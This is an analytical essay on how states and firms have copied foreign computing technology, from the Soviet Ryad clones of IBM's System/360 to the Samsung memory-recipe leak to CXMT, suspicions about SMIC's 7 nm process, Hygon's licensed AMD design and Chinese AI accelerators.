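In the mid-1960s several Soviet teams were each designing their own computer. One of the best, the BESM-6, did about a million operations a second, but the country had very little general-purpose software. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project for the next generation of machines, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody had seriously tried to write a full operating system or the other programs that applications rely on.

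In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet bookshops sold translations of the System/360 manuals. In January 1967 a Soviet commission concluded that the country's new computers should reproduce a foreign model exactly so that they could run foreign programs.

The Soviet government first tried to pay for a design. It talked to French companies, and until the end of 1969 it looked into licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in Germany, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time. An American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market. The government then chose to reproduce IBM's System/360 without a licence, and the Soviet bloc called the resulting family Ryad, or "row".

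Most Ryad machines did not have copied layouts. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that they used the same instructions as IBM's computers, but that no Ryad model exactly matched an IBM model in arithmetic and storage. The analysts describe in detail an East German circuit board that did not appear to copy any Western board. A modern equivalent would be a chip with a Chinese firm's own layout that ran CUDA programs unmodified.

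The engineers could use little of IBM's detailed design. IBM's microcode, the stored steps a processor follows to carry out each instruction, was practically useless on Soviet circuits because they ran at different speeds from IBM's. CIA analysts suspected that engineers had tried it anyway on an early model, the ES-1020, and that this may have caused some of its failures.

The Soviets copied individual chips. The circuit diagrams for their 155 series of logic chips were at first identical to those of Texas Instruments' 7400 series. After production problems, later versions included an extra transistor to keep the circuit from switching off too slowly. American factories solved the same problem by adding gold to selected parts of the silicon, which required better control of the process. The analysts put Soviet techniques five to seven years behind. The Soviets therefore had to change the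 copied circuit to suit their weaker factories, as SMIC would have to change an Nvidia chip.

Copying the software saved less time than the Soviets had hoped. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers found the work tedious, and few people had experience integrating and testing large systems. Still, the bloc ended up with operating systems that had all the major features of IBM's.

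According to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, the plan was to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980. The bloc built a little over 15,000 in the three decades to 1998. The CIA estimated that Soviet-bloc computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the bloc's computers of the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of about 15 years.

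### Whether the Soviet choice was a mistake

Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on Western export controls, dates the turning point in Soviet computing to 1967, when the leadership moved resources from domestic computer research to foreign licences and hardware. This came within months of an American decision to allow licences for low-performance production lines in Eastern Europe. She argues that the Soviet Union made itself dependent on its adversaries for new ideas in computing. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, the official who had overseen the industry, as saying "we chose the wrong one" of two possible paths.

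Levin disagrees, though he led the project and has an interest in defending it. He points out that the European firms whose machines were the alternative fell steadily further behind IBM. He adds, in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, that following System/360 pushed Soviet disk and tape makers towards international standards.

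Levin's first argument shows that IBM was a better model than ICL, but not that a foreign model was better than a Soviet one. The objection to Cappiello is that the lag came partly from Soviet chips and factories, which Soviet-designed computers would also have used. She accepts that Soviet computing was unlikely to catch up with the West anyway. The more certain loss is that designers who had built competitive machines in the 1950s stopped doing original work.

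Some teams that had started with their own designs also turned to Western ones for the sake of compatibility. Engineers in Yerevan built the NAIRI-3, a minicomputer whose uses were limited because it was not compatible with any other machine. After 1975 they replaced it with the NAIRI-4, whose structure resembled that of the American PDP-11. Soviet factories later made clones of Intel's 8080 and 8086 microprocessors. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the PDP-11, expected Soviet laboratories to examine their chips closely, so they etched a joke in bad Russian onto one of them for whoever was stealing the design.

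CIA analysts expected the Soviet bloc to start spying on IBM itself to stay compatible, because IBM was moving parts of its operating system from ordinary software into proprietary microcode. Anyone copying a governed chip would have the same reason to steal its firmware.

### Samsung's recipe and CXMT's memory

South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees over memory technology that reached CXMT, the company Huawei needs for Chinese HBM. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court found a man surnamed Jeon guilty of leaking Samsung's 18 nm memory technology and using it at CXMT, but cut his sentence from seven years to five, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. A former colleague surnamed Kim, who had led CXMT's first development division, received six years and four months in April.

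The stolen document was a process recipe plan, which lists about 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the equipment and conditions for each. Investigators say an engineer surnamed Park copied Samsung's plan by hand onto 12 pages of notes in 2016 and took it with him. An earlier report, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*, says Jeon did the copying. Park is now the subject of an Interpol notice.

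The evidence for CXMT's own role is weaker than the evidence behind the convictions. Prosecutors cite a document called Project Hefei, which they date to August 2016, a few months after CXMT's founding. They say it set targets of getting Samsung's recipe by September and hiring key engineers by October. *Подробный план по краже технологий Samsung* (2026) notes that this is the prosecution's position and that the court has reached no final conclusion on it. Jeon also testified that CXMT's chief executive had threatened to report Korean employees to their own government if they didn't bring him Samsung's recipes.

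Jeon denied everything at his first trial but admitted it on appeal, and the court gave him credit for testifying in another case, so he had reason to be helpful. Some of his account has support. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT* reports that investigators found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server, in a file called "reference photos". Jeon said CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was far from complete, the recipe came together quickly after Park arrived, and the order of the steps barely changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) to buying all its equipment at once, which Jeon said no company would do without a recipe it was sure of.

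If that is right, CXMT saved a good part of the 1.6 trillion won that Samsung had spent on the technology over five years. But according to Korea JoongAng Daily, CXMT didn't mass-produce memory of the 10 nm class, which includes 18 nm, until 2023, about seven years after Park took his notes. A recipe leaves out much of what engineers learn by running a production line, and CXMT bought some of that knowledge by hiring Samsung's people at two or more times their old salaries.

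*Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to the authorities, the leak helped pave the way for Chinese HBM. If so, a 950DT with CXMT's memory combines a Huawei-designed logic die with memory that depends partly on a stolen process.

Samsung could still take legal action against CXMT. It had announced none by late August, but its subsidiary Samsung Display had earlier brought similar claims against the Chinese screen maker BOE at the US International Trade Commission. A preliminary ruling in 2025 recommended keeping BOE's OLED screens out of the United States for nearly 15 years, and the two companies then settled, probably with BOE paying royalties. The threat matters to CXMT because foreign computer makers are considering buying its memory, but it would matter much less to a company that made copied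 AI chips and sold them only in China.

### SMIC's process and SiCarrier's tools

No court has ruled on whether SMIC copied its 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported finding the process in a cryptocurrency-mining chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* quotes TechInsights as saying that its first images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology", and says the chip had been shipping since July 2021. A later comparison, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found "many similarities", but only subscribers can read the details.

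In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), Scotten Jones, a specialist in chip manufacturing, compared the spacing of the fins (the silicon ridges that form the transistors), the gates, and the second layer of wires in SMIC's and TSMC's processes. SMIC's fins were further apart than those in TSMC's older 10 nm process, but the other two spacings were the same. The two matches could mean that SMIC had TSMC's process documents. But a foundry might also choose the same spacings openly so that customers could move designs over from TSMC, and SMIC had hired a former TSMC research director, Liang Mong-song, to run its development.

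SMIC's history makes the suspicion easier to believe. TSMC sued it twice over trade secrets in older processes. SMIC settled the first case for $175 million in 2005. It lost the second before a California jury in 2009, then paid another $200 million and gave TSMC some of its own shares. SMIC still went on to develop the process it now uses to make Ascend dies.

The evidence that Huawei copies chipmaking tools is weaker. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei created SiCarrier to do this and that SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion, but they don't name a copied machine. A Shenzhen government fund has invested in SiCarrier and in two other companies with ties to Huawei, according to TechNode's *Semicon China 2025* (2025), so the local state at least shares the cost.

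SiCarrier presented more than 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025. All About Industries' *ASML is gradually getting competition in China* reports that the company did not show a full lithography machine, although it claimed to have one for the much older 28 nm generation. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) says that SiCarrier has sold some measurement and inspection tools to leading Chinese factories. None of this shows where the designs came from. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, expects reverse engineering and theft to help Chinese toolmakers, but says they also need access to foreign components and the know-how of experienced staff.

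### Hygon and the other Chinese processor firms

Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors, obtained a complete modern Western design legally. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. Hygon's first chips closely resembled AMD's own and ran the same x86 programs, which is what server customers needed. Hygon replaced AMD's encryption functions with ones that follow Chinese national standards.

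Hygon's replacement of the security parts in AMD's processor to suit the Chinese state is the closest known parallel to a copy with the governing functions left out. Hygon had AMD's permission and design files, however, so the case shows only that a licensee can make such a change. In June 2019 the United States put Hygon on the Entity List, and AMD said it would license no newer designs. Hygon has had to develop its later chips from what it already had.

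Chinese makers of AI accelerators mostly started from their own architectures. Cambricon's founders published research on neural-network processors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences before setting up the company in 2016, and Huawei used a Cambricon design in a phone chip the following year. Patel and colleagues report that Cambricon's accelerators are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance.

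Biren presented its BR100 at the Hot Chips conference in 2022, claiming about the same 16-bit arithmetic speed as an H100 from two dies made on TSMC's 7 nm-class process. A few months later, American export controls cut Biren off from TSMC before the chip could sell in quantity. Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's business in China, wrote software called MUSA with a tool for translating CUDA programs. Like Huawei with SIMT, Moore Threads imitated the way programmers use Nvidia's chips.

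None of this rules out a borrowed block inside one of these chips, and the Ascend teardowns don't help because they cover only Huawei's chips. Hygon also sells accelerators, and their software resembles AMD's, so a detailed comparison of one with an AMD chip would be especially useful.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the conditions that each firm or state faced. "Original" means the foreign product or process that it could have copied.

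| Case | Software it had to run | Own designers at the start | Manufacturing | Could it buy the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad computers | IBM's programs | Several teams | Chips 5–7 years behind | A few machines, but no licence |
| CXMT's memory | None | New company, hired from Samsung | No production line yet | Finished memory, but not the recipe |
| SMIC's 7 nm-class process | None | Yes | Behind TSMC | No |
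| Hygon's processors | x86 programs | No comparable design | Foreign foundry | Yes, with a licence |
| Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads | CUDA programs, partly through PyTorch | Yes | TSMC, until controls | Yes, until October 2022 |
| Ascend | CUDA programs, partly through PyTorch | Yes | TSMC, then SMIC | Not legally after 2020 |

Software best explains why some states and firms copied and others designed. Soviet planners and Hygon's customers both wanted to run a large stock of existing programs unchanged, so both turned to foreign designs. AI developers are less tied to Nvidia's CUDA, because models written in PyTorch can also run through Huawei's CANN. Huawei could therefore win customers by adapting a few popular models, such as DeepSeek's, while a Soviet ministry with no operating system of its own had no such shortcut.

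The Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360 even though it had capable designers. Lebedev's institute, which had built the BESM-6, was sceptical of System/360 and took little part in the early planning. The ministry wanted one compatible family to replace many rival machines, while each factory director wanted to keep his own. Huawei's designers, software engineers and salesmen, by contrast, all work for one company, which made its own choice. A government choosing between several weak domestic chips might again decide that a foreign standard was the easiest way to settle the dispute.

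Copying a manufacturing process helps a country with poor factories more than copying a chip does. A better process improves every chip a factory makes, whereas the quality of Soviet production lines still limited the copied Texas Instruments circuits. This may be why the Korean cases and the suspicions about SMIC concern manufacturing. It also suggests that a Chinese firm with access to stolen files would gain more from SK Hynix's process for making HBM than from an Nvidia chip layout.

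The effect of being able to buy the original is harder to judge. Chinese companies had little reason to copy Nvidia's chips while they could buy the A800. But on Cappiello's account, the prospect of foreign licences drew Soviet money away from native computers, and the country ended up copying when the licences fell through. Beijing may be rationing the H200 out of a similar worry about Ascend. A governed chip on open sale could weaken a state's own chip designers in the same way, provided the state let its companies buy it.
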